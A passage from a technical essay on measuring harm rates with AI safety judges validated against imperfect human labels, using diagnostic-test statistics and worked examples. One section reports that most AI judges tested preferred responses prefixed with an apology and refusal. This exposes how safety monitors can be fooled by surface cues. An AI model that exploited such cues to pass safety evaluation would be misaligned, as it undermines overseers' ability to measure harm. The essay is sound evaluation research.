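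Both covariances can also be negative, if the judge tends to catch what the labeller misses and vice versa. Subtil and colleagues give a medical example, in which two tests detect different subgroups of patients. For harm judges, a model might recognise a dangerous chemical by name but miss sarcasm, while a crowd worker does the reverse. But when errors are rare, few would overlap by chance anyway, so negative covariance can't reduce the overlap much. With the error rates of the running example, apparent sensitivity can fall anywhere from 54.4%, less than three points below the independent case, to 100%, depending on which outputs the judge and the labeller get wrong.

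Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, reach a similar conclusion by counting. They sort the reference's mistakes into four groups, according to whether each is a missed case or a false alarm and whether the new test makes the same mistake. Apparent sensitivity can be too low, too high or, if the errors happen to cancel, exactly right, depending on the sizes of these groups, none of which an ordinary validation reveals.

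One set of labels can also bias sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. In a study that Pavlou and colleagues describe, researchers compared chest CT scans for COVID-19 with a single PCR test, which can miss early infections. The scans appeared to have 97% sensitivity and 25% specificity, but the researchers acknowledged that the sensitivity might be too high and the specificity too low. This could happen if PCR missed some infections that the scans also missed and others that the scans detected. The first group would not be counted as scan errors, and the second would be counted as false alarms.

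### Why errors are likely to be shared

The judge and the labeller can share errors because some outputs are harder than others. Medical tests often detect severe disease more easily than mild disease, and Subtil and colleagues cite this as one reason why tests fail on the same patients. Suppose 400 of the 500 harmful outputs are blatant and 100 are subtle. The judge and the labeller both catch every blatant one, and each independently catches a random half of the subtle ones. Each has a sensitivity of 90%, but on average they both miss 25 harmful outputs, compared with 5 under conditional independence. Almost any realistic set of outputs contains easy and hard cases, so conditional independence is seldom exactly true.

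Training can create a stronger link between the judge's errors and the raters' errors. Some of the DICES raters described earlier apparently marked a safe answer as unsafe if the user had written something harmful. A classifier trained on their labels would learn to do the same, and would score well against those labels. Keeping the test conversations out of the training data would not prevent this, because the classifier would have learned the raters' habit rather than particular conversations. Asselineau and colleagues describe a comparable link among the three tests in their study that detect campylobacter by its antigens. They note that tests relying on the same antigens can make the same error, and the model that best fitted their data allowed for shared errors among these three.

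Even without common training, a judge and a labeller may misread the same unclear policy or react to the same surface cues. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested eleven AI judges on responses to 576 safety-related prompts. In one experiment, they paired each response with a copy that added an apology and a refusal before the original text. The two versions were equally safe, and a judge could declare a tie. Nine judges preferred the apologetic copy, by net margins of 39 to 97 percentage points, one preferred the original, and one was close to neutral. In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and adding the apology to one model's responses shifted that model's win rate by at most 15 points.

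Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain why human labels may fail to expose this weakness. If 80% of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge that just looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time. In their results, judges that agreed more with people were not reliably more robust to such cues. This is a problem even if every human label is correct, because the agreement won't carry over to data without the cue. For people to share the judge's errors, they must fall for the cue too. A hurried labeller might well mark a response as safe when it opens with a refusal and then complies, but the experiment tested models and doesn't show how often people do this. It also used judges from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and current models may be harder to fool.

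### Comparing one judge with another

Researchers often validate several judges on the same labels in order to pick the best. This seems safer than trusting any single figure, because wrong labels should handicap all candidates alike. They do so only under certain conditions. The table compares four judges using the labeller and the 10,000 outputs from the running example:

| Judge | True sensitivity / specificity | Apparent sensitivity / specificity | Overall agreement with labeller |
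|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% / 95% | 57.0% / 94.5% | 91.8% |
| Shared errors | 90% / 95% | 93.4% / 97.4% | 97.1% |
| Never wrong | 100% / 100% | 61.2% / 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Flags too much, independent errors | 88% / 85% | 59.7% / 84.6% | 82.8% |

The first two judges are equally accurate, but their apparent sensitivities are 36 points apart. The judge with shared errors has higher overall agreement with the labeller than the perfect judge does, and a higher Cohen's kappa (0.81 against 0.71). A team that chose its judge by agreement with this labeller would pick the one that repeats the labeller's mistakes over the one that makes none.

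The last row shows that a ranking can be wrong even without shared errors. This judge has lower true sensitivity and specificity than the first, but its apparent sensitivity is higher. It flags more harmless outputs, so by chance it flags more of those that the labeller flagged by mistake. Anyone who read both figures would notice its low apparent specificity, but a leaderboard based on sensitivity alone would rank it above the first judge.

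How serious this is in practice depends on the labels. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) simulated realistic comparisons of two medical tests and found that imperfect references caused relatively little bias in the *difference* between the tests' sensitivities or specificities. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's errors were not. The first two judges in the table differ in this way.

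Menten and Lesaffre also found that the bias depends on the statistic used. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct result under two tests, was substantially biased even when errors were uncorrelated. This is because a small drop from a figure close to 100% greatly changes the odds. In the running example, two judges with independent errors and a sensitivity of 90% might have specificities of 95% and 99%. Their apparent specificities would be 94.5% and 98.5%, so the difference would stay at about four points. But the true odds of passing a harmless output are 19 to 1 and 99 to 1, a ratio of 5.2, while the apparent ratio is only 3.8.

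Real data on two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, fit this pattern. When Menten and Lesaffre treated microscopic examination of tissue as a perfect reference, they estimated the tests' specificities at 76% to 79% and 80% to 82%, depending on the model. When they allowed for errors in the reference, the estimates rose to about 90% to 91% and 93% to 94%, so the first analysis had apparently understated both specificities by more than ten points. The gap between the tests changed much less, from 1.5 to 5.3 points in the first analysis to about 3 points in the second.

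The reassuring result holds only when every test is compared with the same reference. In another simulation, the two tests tended to have different references, and treating these as perfect substantially biased the comparisons. Published results for harm judges often use different references too, since each paper tends to have its own annotators, policy and mix of outputs, so a judge with 95% sensitivity in one paper isn't necessarily better than a judge with 85% in another.

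Even when judges are compared on the same labels, one may be more closely linked to those labels than the others. For example, Huang and colleagues adjusted the scoring instructions to Claude, so any mistakes in the instructions could affect both Claude and the annotators. Anyone comparing judges should find out whether a candidate was trained on labels from the same annotators or had its prompt adjusted to fit them. If so, a lead of a few points over an unconnected judge is weak evidence that it detects harm better.

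### Agreement or accuracy?

Epidemiologists were studying these effects by the 1960s. Buck and Gart (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, examined how indices of agreement depend on prevalence. In a companion paper, they modelled the comparison of a new test with an established one. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, list this approach among the methods that require knowing the established test's error rates. They also cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined gold standard.

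In *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, Valenstein (1990) warned that even a highly accurate standard can cause considerable distortion. Hawkins and colleagues quote his hypothetical example, in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have a sensitivity of 67.1%. Valenstein also argued that the distortions go in predictable directions, whereas Hawkins and colleagues warned against generalising about direction. The formulas reconcile the two views, because the direction is predictable if the errors are independent, but a validation doesn't show whether they are.

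The FDA guidance allows for this uncertainty by replacing sensitivity and specificity with positive and negative percent agreement when the comparison method isn't an accepted reference standard. Researchers should also report confidence intervals, the full two-by-two table and how the comparison method worked. If agreement is poor, the new test may be better or worse than the comparison method, and according to the guidance, no statistical method can determine which from these data.

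The guidance also discourages using overall agreement on its own. In its example, two tests each agree with the comparison method on 96.5% of 572 people, but one agrees with 67.8% of the method's positive results and the other with 97.6%. The direction of the comparison also matters. In the running example with independent errors, the judge flags 57.0% of the outputs that the labeller flagged, but the labeller flagged only 45.3% of those that the judge flagged. A report that gives only "agreement on harmful outputs" could mean either percentage.

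By this convention, WildGuard's 98% and 88% in the study by Eiras and colleagues are its positive and negative percent agreement with a majority vote of three annotators, unless the field accepts such a vote as the best available way to establish harm. Whatever they are called, these figures change with the harm rate and rise when the judge and the labellers make the same errors, so readers also need to know the labelled harm rate and any connection between the judge and the labellers. Researchers need further information, such as the labellers' own error rates, to recover the judge's true sensitivity and specificity.

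## What happens to a harm rate that is corrected with imperfect labels?

The judge in the running example flags 9.25% of outputs, although only 5% are harmful. Researchers who knew the judge's true sensitivity and specificity could recover the 5% with a standard formula. They usually have only the apparent values. With the apparent values from one ordinary validation, the formula gives a harm rate of 7.35%, and with those from another it gives a negative number.

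### The standard correction

The share of outputs that a judge flags depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the harm rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a tutorial for epidemiologists, solves that relation for the harm rate:

corrected harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the judge's false-alarm rate from its flag rate. In the running example, the judge flags 9.25% of outputs and would flag 5% even if none were harmful, which leaves 4.25%. The denominator, Youden's index, is how much the flag rate would rise if the harm rate went from 0% to 100%. Here it is 0.85, and dividing 4.25% by 0.85 gives the true harm rate, 5%, without anyone having to identify which flags are wrong.

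Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. It fails if the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, because the denominator is then zero. It also needs unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out, and validating the judge against imperfect labels doesn't provide them.

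### The same mix of outputs: the labelled harm rate comes back

Suppose the researcher validates the judge on a random sample of the 10,000 outputs, labelled by the labeller from the running example. If the judge and the labeller err independently, the judge's apparent sensitivity is 57.0% and its apparent specificity 94.5%. With unrounded values, the formula gives

(0.0925 + 0.9454 − 1) ÷ (0.5704 + 0.9454 − 1) = 0.0735

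This is the labelled harm rate, which the researcher could have estimated by counting the "harmful" labels. It is no coincidence. Write L for the labelled harm rate, A for apparent sensitivity and B for apparent specificity. Every flagged output has one human label or the other, so

flag rate = A × L + (1 − B) × (1 − L)

and therefore L = (flag rate + B − 1) ÷ (A + B − 1)

The right-hand side of the second line is the correction calculated with apparent values. The proof holds however the judge's errors are related to the labeller's, so the judge that shares the labeller's errors also gets a corrected rate of 7.35%. A perfect judge would flag exactly 5% of the outputs, which is the true rate, and the correction would change that to 7.35% as well.

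A better judge therefore cannot bring the corrected rate any closer to the truth. Only better labels can, and for rare harms they have to be very good. The labeller in the running example catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, so

labelled harm rate = 3% + 0.87 × harm rate

This labeller marks 3% of harmless outputs as harmful, so no model can get a labelled harm rate below 3%, except by chance in a small sample. The labels also make improvements look much smaller than they are. If a developer cuts the true harm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the labelled rate falls from 3.87% to 3.09%, so a 90% reduction looks like a reduction of about 20%.

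The correction also becomes unstable near this floor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns of this instability when Youden's index is small, and wrong labels can make the apparent index tiny even for a good judge. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the judge's true index is still 0.85, but its apparent index is about 0.025, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rate moves the corrected rate by 4 percentage points.

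### A different mix of outputs: a harm rate below zero

Researchers often validate a judge on a set with many harmful outputs and then use it on traffic with few. If the labels are right, the Rogan–Gladen estimator allows this, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of harmful outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an advantage of the estimator, which stays unbiased when the validation and test sets have different true rates. The paper assumes that the judge treats truly positive and truly negative items the same way in both sets. Of the methods compared in its simulation, only this estimator stayed unbiased.

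The simulation had true labels by construction. With the labeller from the running example, the result is very different. On a half-harmful set, the judge's apparent sensitivity is 87.3% and its apparent specificity 87.1%. Applied to the flag rate of 9.25%, they give

(0.0925 + 0.8706 − 1) ÷ (0.8726 + 0.8706 − 1) = −0.05

or minus 5%. A harm rate can't be negative, so the usual practice is to cut such results off at zero. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection from industrial vibrations, does this with its corrected rates, and Lee and colleagues do it with the ends of their confidence intervals. The researcher would report a harm rate of zero for a set with 500 harmful outputs in it.

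Label error alone causes this. The judge's true accuracy is the same in both sets, and with perfect labels the half-harmful set would have given the correct harm rate of 5%. But the harms that the labeller missed in that set raise the judge's apparent false-alarm rate from 5% to 12.9%, which is more than the 9.25% it flags in total.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the bias in an estimator that uses slightly wrong values for a judge's error rates. When failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate biases the result far more than an equal error in the sensitivity. At a harm rate of 5%, it causes 19 times as much bias.

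The next table shows the corrected harm rates for traffic with different true harm rates, first using accuracy measured on the same mix and then using accuracy measured on the half-harmful set. Errors are independent in every case.

| True harm rate | Judge's flag rate | Corrected, same mix | Corrected, half-harmful set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 3.9% | −9.5% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 7.35% | −5.0% |
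| 20% | 22.0% | 20.4% | 12.2% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

With the half-harmful set, the corrected estimate is zero or less whenever the true harm rate is below 9.3%. A confidence interval does not reveal this error. Lee and colleagues' interval allows for sampling error in both the flag rate and the validation. If the half-harmful validation contains 100 outputs with each label, their 95% interval typically runs from 0 to 2.7% after truncation, which excludes the true rate of 5%. With 1,000 outputs of each label, the whole interval lies below zero before truncation.

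A less extreme difference in mix can distort a comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that researchers can in principle measure a judge's accuracy once and reuse it for several models, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a developer validates the judge on an old model, 20% of whose outputs are harmful, and reuses the accuracy figures for a new model with a harm rate of 5%. The corrected rates are 20.4% and 2.9%, so the update seems to have cut the harm rate by 86%, when the true reduction is 75%. Fresh labels for the new model would have given a corrected rate of 7.35% and understated the reduction, at 64%.

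*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to real data, though not to measure harm. GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of comments by different reviewers into similar and not similar. On 164 labelled pairs, 70 of them labelled similar, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity was 96.8%. The paper states that it assumes the same error rates in the full set, and that this is untested for pairs of human reviewers. The correction also depends on the labels being right. The specificity is below 100% only because the model called three of the 94 pairs labelled not similar similar. If the model called 5% of some group of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%. If the model was right about those three pairs and the labels were wrong, it would be about 6%.

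### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that needs neither sensitivity nor specificity. The judge labels everything, and people label a random sample of the same outputs. The researcher takes the average of the judge's verdicts and adds the average gap between human label and judge verdict in the sample:

estimate = judge's flag rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's flag rate) in the sample

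In the running example, the judge flags 9.25% of all outputs. On average, the labeller marks 7.35% of a random sample as harmful and the judge flags 9.25% of it, a gap of −1.9 points. Adding this gap to the judge's overall rate gives an estimate of 7.35%, which is the labelled harm rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give a one-line proof that the method is unbiased. The judge's average is added once and subtracted once, so only the average of the human labels remains. They call those labels ground truth. If the labels contain mistakes, then by the same proof the mistakes remain in the estimate.

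The sample has to be random, or weighted to represent all outputs. Using the half-harmful set without weights, the method gives 8.25%. With perfect labels it would give 11.75%, which is the weakness that Lee and colleagues point out. Imperfect labels bring the estimate nearer to the truth here only because two errors partly cancel.

What prediction-powered inference can offer over a plain count of the human labels is precision. Dorner and colleagues show that, for the best-weighted version of the method, the gain depends on the correlation ρ between judge verdicts and human labels. However many verdicts the judge supplies, they can stretch the human labels by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²). For three judges from the running example, this limit is:

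| Judge | True sensitivity / specificity | Human labels worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% / 95% | 1.3 times their number |
| Never wrong | 100% / 100% | 2.1 times |
| Shared errors | 90% / 95% | 3.0 times |

The judge that repeats the labeller's mistakes improves precision the most, more than the judge that makes no mistakes, because the gain depends only on how well a judge predicts the labels. All three estimates centre on 7.35%, while the true rate is 5%, so the extra precision narrows the interval around the wrong value. Even without a judge, about 475 random labels from this labeller are enough for a typical 95% interval to exclude the true rate.

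Dorner and colleagues show that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can more than halve the number of human labels needed. In a safety test, the model's accuracy is the share of its outputs labelled harmless, so the condition holds when the judge agrees with the labels no more often than a judge that calls everything harmless. Many judges of rare harms may meet this condition, because calling everything harmless usually matches the labels when harm is rare. The first judge in the table meets it, since it agrees with 91.8% of the labels and 92.65% of outputs are labelled harmless.

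### What recent methods assume about their labels

Statisticians have improved both approaches in the past two years, mostly by getting tighter intervals from fewer human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) reports that the dominant approach to errors in machine-made labels relies on gold-standard labels for a sampled subset. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, observe that existing methods usually treat the human labels as correct. They add that using one person's label, or a majority vote, in place of the truth carries the human bias into the result.

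Lee and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume human disagreement is absent or settled by a fixed procedure, and that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth. Their main test on real data uses Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They treated the votes as the truth, had GPT-4.1-mini predict them, and used a tenth of the votes to measure its accuracy. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals for six models contained the win rate according to visitors' votes 95% to 99% of the time. That win rate is a sensible target when measuring preferences, but the same check on harm labels would show only that the interval covers the labelled harm rate.

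*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. The developer sets a limit for the failure rate, say 2%, and the method converts it into a limit for the judge's flag rate, using the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate as estimated from a small human-labelled set. It then lowers the flag-rate limit to allow for sampling error in those two estimates. The model passes if the judge's flag rate is below the lowered limit. If the developer chooses a 5% error level, the method guarantees that a model whose failure rate is at or above the developer's limit will pass no more than about 5% of the time.

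The proof treats the human label as a fixed and correct property of each response. With the labeller from the running example and labels from the same mix of outputs, the test would be too cautious and would nearly always fail to certify a completely harmless model against a limit of 2%, because the model's labelled harm rate is 3%. With error rates from 1,000 outputs of each label in the half-harmful set, the test can instead certify a model that exceeds the limit. For a limit of 1%, a model passes if the judge flags up to about 11.9% of its outputs. The judge flags 9.25% of outputs from a model with a true harm rate of 5%, so that model passes. Feng and colleagues describe both of their datasets as random samples, so using the half-harmful set departs from their design, but the calculation would not reveal the problem. They acknowledge that safety labels are often noisy, and their ethics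 statement says that a certificate is relative to the human-labelled data and inherits its biases.

Shen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Noisy but Valid*, observe that a small labelled set can yield implausible error rates for the judge. Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate together, choosing the combination that makes all the observed labels most likely. It keeps each of the judge's two rates within a range, by default a 75% credible interval. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of model responses with safety labels, a version of the method that groups outputs by the judge's confidence had a mean squared error over 30% lower than competing methods when labels were scarce.

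The paper describes the human label as the output of an "oracle", and the ranges come from those same labels. The ranges account for chance error in a small sample but not for wrong labels, so the judges are "boundedly bad" only relative to the labellers. With 1,000 random labels in the running example, the range for the judge's sensitivity would be about 50% to 63%, which would exclude the true value of 90% from the start.

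*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers outputs that arrive one at a time. For each output, the method uses the verdicts of several AI judges to estimate how uncertain the human label is, and sets the probability of a human check accordingly. A human label on an output that had a one-in-ten chance of being checked counts ten times, which offsets the uneven selection. The resulting interval is valid at every moment, so researchers can check it repeatedly and stop when it is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee when used this way. On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

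This method assumes nothing about the judges, which may be biased and may share errors with each other. It requires only that the probability of each check is known and always above zero. Gao and colleagues define their target as the population mean of human labels, so when the method is applied to harm, their guarantee covers the labelled harm rate, not the true harm rate.

### Is the labelled harm rate the right target?

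A defender of these methods can reply that they are meant to measure the labelled harm rate. On this view, whether a reply is offensive depends only on what suitable people say about it, so it makes no sense to call their labels mistaken. Chew and Williams take a version of this position for subjective tasks. They define the true label as the one that a stated adjudication procedure would assign, and say that any claim about an objective quantity also requires assuming that the procedure captures that quantity.

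The defence is fair when the question is about the labelling procedure itself. A company may want to know how often its review board would reject a model's answers, because the board's decision is what counts under its policy. A researcher may want to know what share of answers a certain group of users finds insulting. In both cases, a label is correct if the board or the users gave it under the conditions the study describes.

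This defence is much weaker for labels that the labellers would take back. Someone who passed a dangerous recipe because they were tired, or flagged a harmless answer because the question was rude, failed to apply their own standard of harm. If the same people would change many of their labels after a second, careful look, the first labels are a poor definition of harm. The defence also fails where harm depends on facts, such as whether attack code works or a drug dose is lethal. And when a company announces that 3% of its model's answers are harmful, readers will take the figure to describe the answers rather than the labellers' judgements.

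Even where the labelled harm rate is the right target, the defence applies only to methods that recover it. With labels from the half-harmful set, the standard correction gives minus 5%, which is neither the harm rate nor the labelled harm rate of 7.35%. To estimate the labelled rate for a given body of traffic, a researcher has to label a random or properly weighted sample of it. The result also depends on the labellers and their instructions, so if a developer changes either between two models, the rate can change even when the outputs are the same.

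## What can be recovered when the labellers' error rates are known?

A researcher who knows how often the labeller errs can correct the labelled harm rate in the same way as a judge's flag rate. The labeller in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, so

corrected harm rate = (0.0735 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05

When the labeller's error rates are known, researchers can calculate the true harm rate without using the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't matter whether the judge and the labeller make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes do matter when estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The labeller's error rates yield a single value for each if the judge's and labeller's errors are assumed to be independent, but only a range without that assumption. Medical statisticians have worked on both cases. In a systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation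 methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) found seven methods that correct for a reference standard of known accuracy, six of which give a single value.

### Where the error rates come from

Companies that hire crowd workers often plant items with known answers among the ordinary ones and count how many each worker gets right. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes these *gold questions* as common practice. Their main weakness is that the answers have to be beyond dispute. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a company and its paid annotators, and conclude that gold questions should have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary items. This suits their purpose of checking whether annotators are making an effort, but a researcher who needs an error rate has to know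 how often labellers are wrong across all items, including the doubtful ones.

Many of the labellers' errors may be on borderline items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which an AI model labels content under the company's policies and specialists review its decisions. The specialists typically find that the model's false positives are borderline material and rarely benign content. If people's false positives are similar, a set of clear-cut gold questions will miss most of them and overstate the labellers' accuracy.

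Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can also work out which items are likely to be planted gold questions, because the set is small. The workers can then take more care over those than over the rest. A larger set would help. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) advises making gold tasks numerous and varied enough to represent the real data, but warns that preparing them takes a lot of time.

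Having specialists relabel a random subsample avoids the bias towards easy items. Dobi and colleagues sample content with known probabilities, favouring items that many people saw or that a risk model scored highly, and use the same sampling design to choose the items for checking the labeller. They warn that a validation set chosen for convenience gives the wrong error rates if the labeller does worse on risky or widely seen content. This approach is weak in that it treats the specialists' labels as the truth. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, describes the resulting regress in medicine, where researchers need a second reference test of known accuracy to measure the first, and would have to measure the second against a third.

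Researchers can also take the error rates from earlier studies. This saves them from measuring the rates themselves, but the earlier labellers may have had different training, a different policy or harder material. The disagreements among Berlin and Swanda's annotators suggest that the rates can vary widely between categories of harm even within one study, so a rate from one category could be badly wrong for another.

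### The correction when errors are independent

Staquet and colleagues published a correction for medical tests in 1981. Applied to a harm judge, it reads:

true judge sensitivity = (judge flag rate × labeller specificity − share flagged by the judge only) ÷ (labelled harm rate − (1 − labeller specificity))

Why this works is easiest to see in the earlier symbols, with π for the harm rate, J for the judge and L for the labeller. If errors are independent, the two terms in the numerator are

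flag rate × Sp_L = π × Se_J × Sp_L + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_J) × Sp_L

flagged by the judge only = π × Se_J × (1 − Se_L) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_J) × Sp_L

Both lines end with the same term, so subtracting the second from the first removes the judge's false alarms and leaves π × Se_J × (Se_L + Sp_L − 1). Dividing this by the denominator, which equals π × (Se_L + Sp_L − 1), gives Se_J.

In the running example, the judge flags 9.25% of outputs, and 5.0575% are outputs that only the judge flags. The formula gives

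(0.0925 × 0.97 − 0.050575) ÷ (0.0735 − 0.03) = 0.03915 ÷ 0.0435 = 0.90

The researcher recovers the true sensitivity of 90% from labels against which the judge had appeared to catch only 57% of harmful outputs. The matching formula for specificity is

true judge specificity = (judge pass rate × labeller sensitivity − share flagged by the labeller only) ÷ (labeller sensitivity − labelled harm rate)

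and it gives the true 95%. The correction that Gart and Buck proposed in 1966 looks quite different, but Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, show that it is equivalent to Staquet's.

### How precisely must researchers know the labeller's specificity?

The formula for the judge's sensitivity uses the labeller's specificity but not the labeller's sensitivity. When harm is rare, a small mistake in that one number has a very large effect. The next table applies the correction to the running example and to a set in which half the outputs are harmful. The labeller's true specificity is 97% throughout, and only the researcher's assumption about it changes:

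| Assumed labeller specificity | Corrected judge sensitivity, 5% harmful | Corrected judge sensitivity, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 114% | 91% |
| 97% (correct) | 90% | 90% |
| 98% | 75% | 89% |
| 99.5% | 61% | 88% |
| 100% (no correction) | 57% | 87% |

With 5% harmful outputs, assuming that the labeller's specificity is 98% instead of 97% lowers the judge's corrected sensitivity by 15 percentage points, and assuming 96% raises it above 100%, which is impossible. The correction divides by the labelled harm rate minus the labeller's assumed false-alarm rate. In the running example, this denominator is 7.35% − 3% = 4.35%, so an error of one percentage point in the assumed rate changes it by almost a quarter. As the assumed false-alarm rate approaches 7.35%, the denominator approaches zero and the corrected sensitivity grows without limit.

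The row for 99.5% shows what could happen if the gold questions are too easy. The researcher might conclude that the labeller almost never raises a false alarm, and the correction would then raise the judge's estimated sensitivity only from 57% to 61%. Because 61% looks plausible, the researcher would have no reason to suspect that it is still about 29 points too low.

To estimate the judge's corrected sensitivity to within about five points, a researcher would need to measure the labeller's specificity on roughly 15,000 outputs known to be harmless, which is more than the whole running example contains. If perfectly reliable specialists relabelled 1,000 random outputs, the 95% interval would be about ±1.1 points for the labeller's specificity and about ±20 points for the judge's corrected sensitivity.

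Scoring the judge directly against the same 1,000 specialist labels would give an interval of only about plus or minus eight points. A team with a good specialist sample would therefore do better to validate the judge on that sample than to use the correction. The correction is more useful when the error rates come from a larger study, or when researchers want to reinterpret published results and no longer have the outputs.

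The judge's specificity is much easier to recover when harm is rare. In the running example, the corrected value stays between 94.5% and 95.6% for any assumed labeller sensitivity from 80% to 100%. In the half-harmful set, the judge's sensitivity hardly depends on that assumption. A researcher can therefore estimate sensitivity on the half-harmful set and specificity on ordinary traffic. Suppose the researcher knows only that the labeller's sensitivity is between 80% and 100% and its specificity between 96% and 98%. Using the two estimates to correct the judge's flag rate of 9.25% gives a harm rate between 4.4% and 5.7%, while correcting the labelled harm rate directly gives 3.5% to 6.9%. The narrower range is valid only if the judge's and labeller's errors are independent and each is as accurate on one set as on the other, which may not hold if the harmful outputs in the half-harmful set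 are unusually blatant.

Dobi and colleagues face a more extreme form of the problem, because violations of some policies are very rare. If 0.1% of views are of violating content, a labeller with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about as many false detections as true ones. Pinterest normally publishes its figures internally without correcting them. It corrects them when the labeller's false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias could be mistaken for a real change. The labeller in the running example is far past the first threshold, because the 3% false-alarm rate is about four tenths of the 7.35% labelled harm rate.

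### The correction in simulations and real studies

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared Staquet's correction with Brenner's 1996 correction. They simulated 200 samples at each of several sizes from 50 to 1,000 patients, with 30% of patients having the disease, and gave both methods the reference test's exact error rates. The reference test was better than the new test in one scenario, worse in another, and equally good in a third. When errors were independent, Staquet's method recovered the true values in all three, though it needed more than about 200 patients when the reference was the worse test. Brenner's method understated sensitivity by more than ten percentage points and did worse than no correction.

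The reason is that Brenner's formula, as the paper gives it, applies the distortion from label errors a second time. It has the same form as the formula that converts true sensitivity into apparent sensitivity, but it starts from the apparent values. In the running example, it would turn the apparent sensitivity of 57% into 42%, when the true value is 90%.

Staquet's method also failed when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease, where it could give values below zero or above 100%. At prevalences of 1% and 2%, some samples had a denominator so close to zero that the average estimated sensitivity was in the trillions. The prevalence of harm in ordinary chatbot traffic would usually fall in this range. Both methods performed poorly when the researchers made the two tests share errors, unless the sharing was very slight.

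The same paper applies the methods to published clinical data. One study compared a cell test for precancerous changes with biopsy in 261 patients with HIV. An earlier study had put the biopsy's sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%. Staquet's correction raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%, while Brenner's lowered it to 50%. A doctor would find a negative result reassuring if the sensitivity were 89%, but not if it were 50%.

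In a dental study, the reference was visual inspection, which found deep decay in only 21 of 407 teeth. Staquet's correction, using error rates from earlier studies, gave sensitivities of 104% and 109% for two fluorescence devices. Researchers can't tell from an impossible value alone whether the assumed error rates are wrong, the sample is too small, or the tests share errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues point out that impossible values can occur even when errors are independent.

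A corrected sensitivity can be wrong even when it is a possible value. In the running example, correcting with the labeller's exact error rates gives an impossible sensitivity of 151% for the judge that shares the labeller's errors. But suppose the judge and the labeller both flag only 40 more of the 10,000 outputs than they would if their errors were independent. The corrected sensitivity is then 99%, which a researcher might report without suspecting an error, although the judge's true sensitivity is 90%.

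### A version for AI judges

Like Lee and colleagues, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* takes the human labels as true in its main analysis, but an appendix extends the method to human error. The paper's judges grade answers, but the same equations apply to harm. They contain two unknowns: the share *a* of outputs that are harmful and flagged by the judge, and the share *b* that are harmless and flagged by the judge. For the labeller in the running example, they are

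share flagged by both = 0.90 × a + 0.03 × b

share flagged by the judge only = 0.10 × a + 0.97 × b

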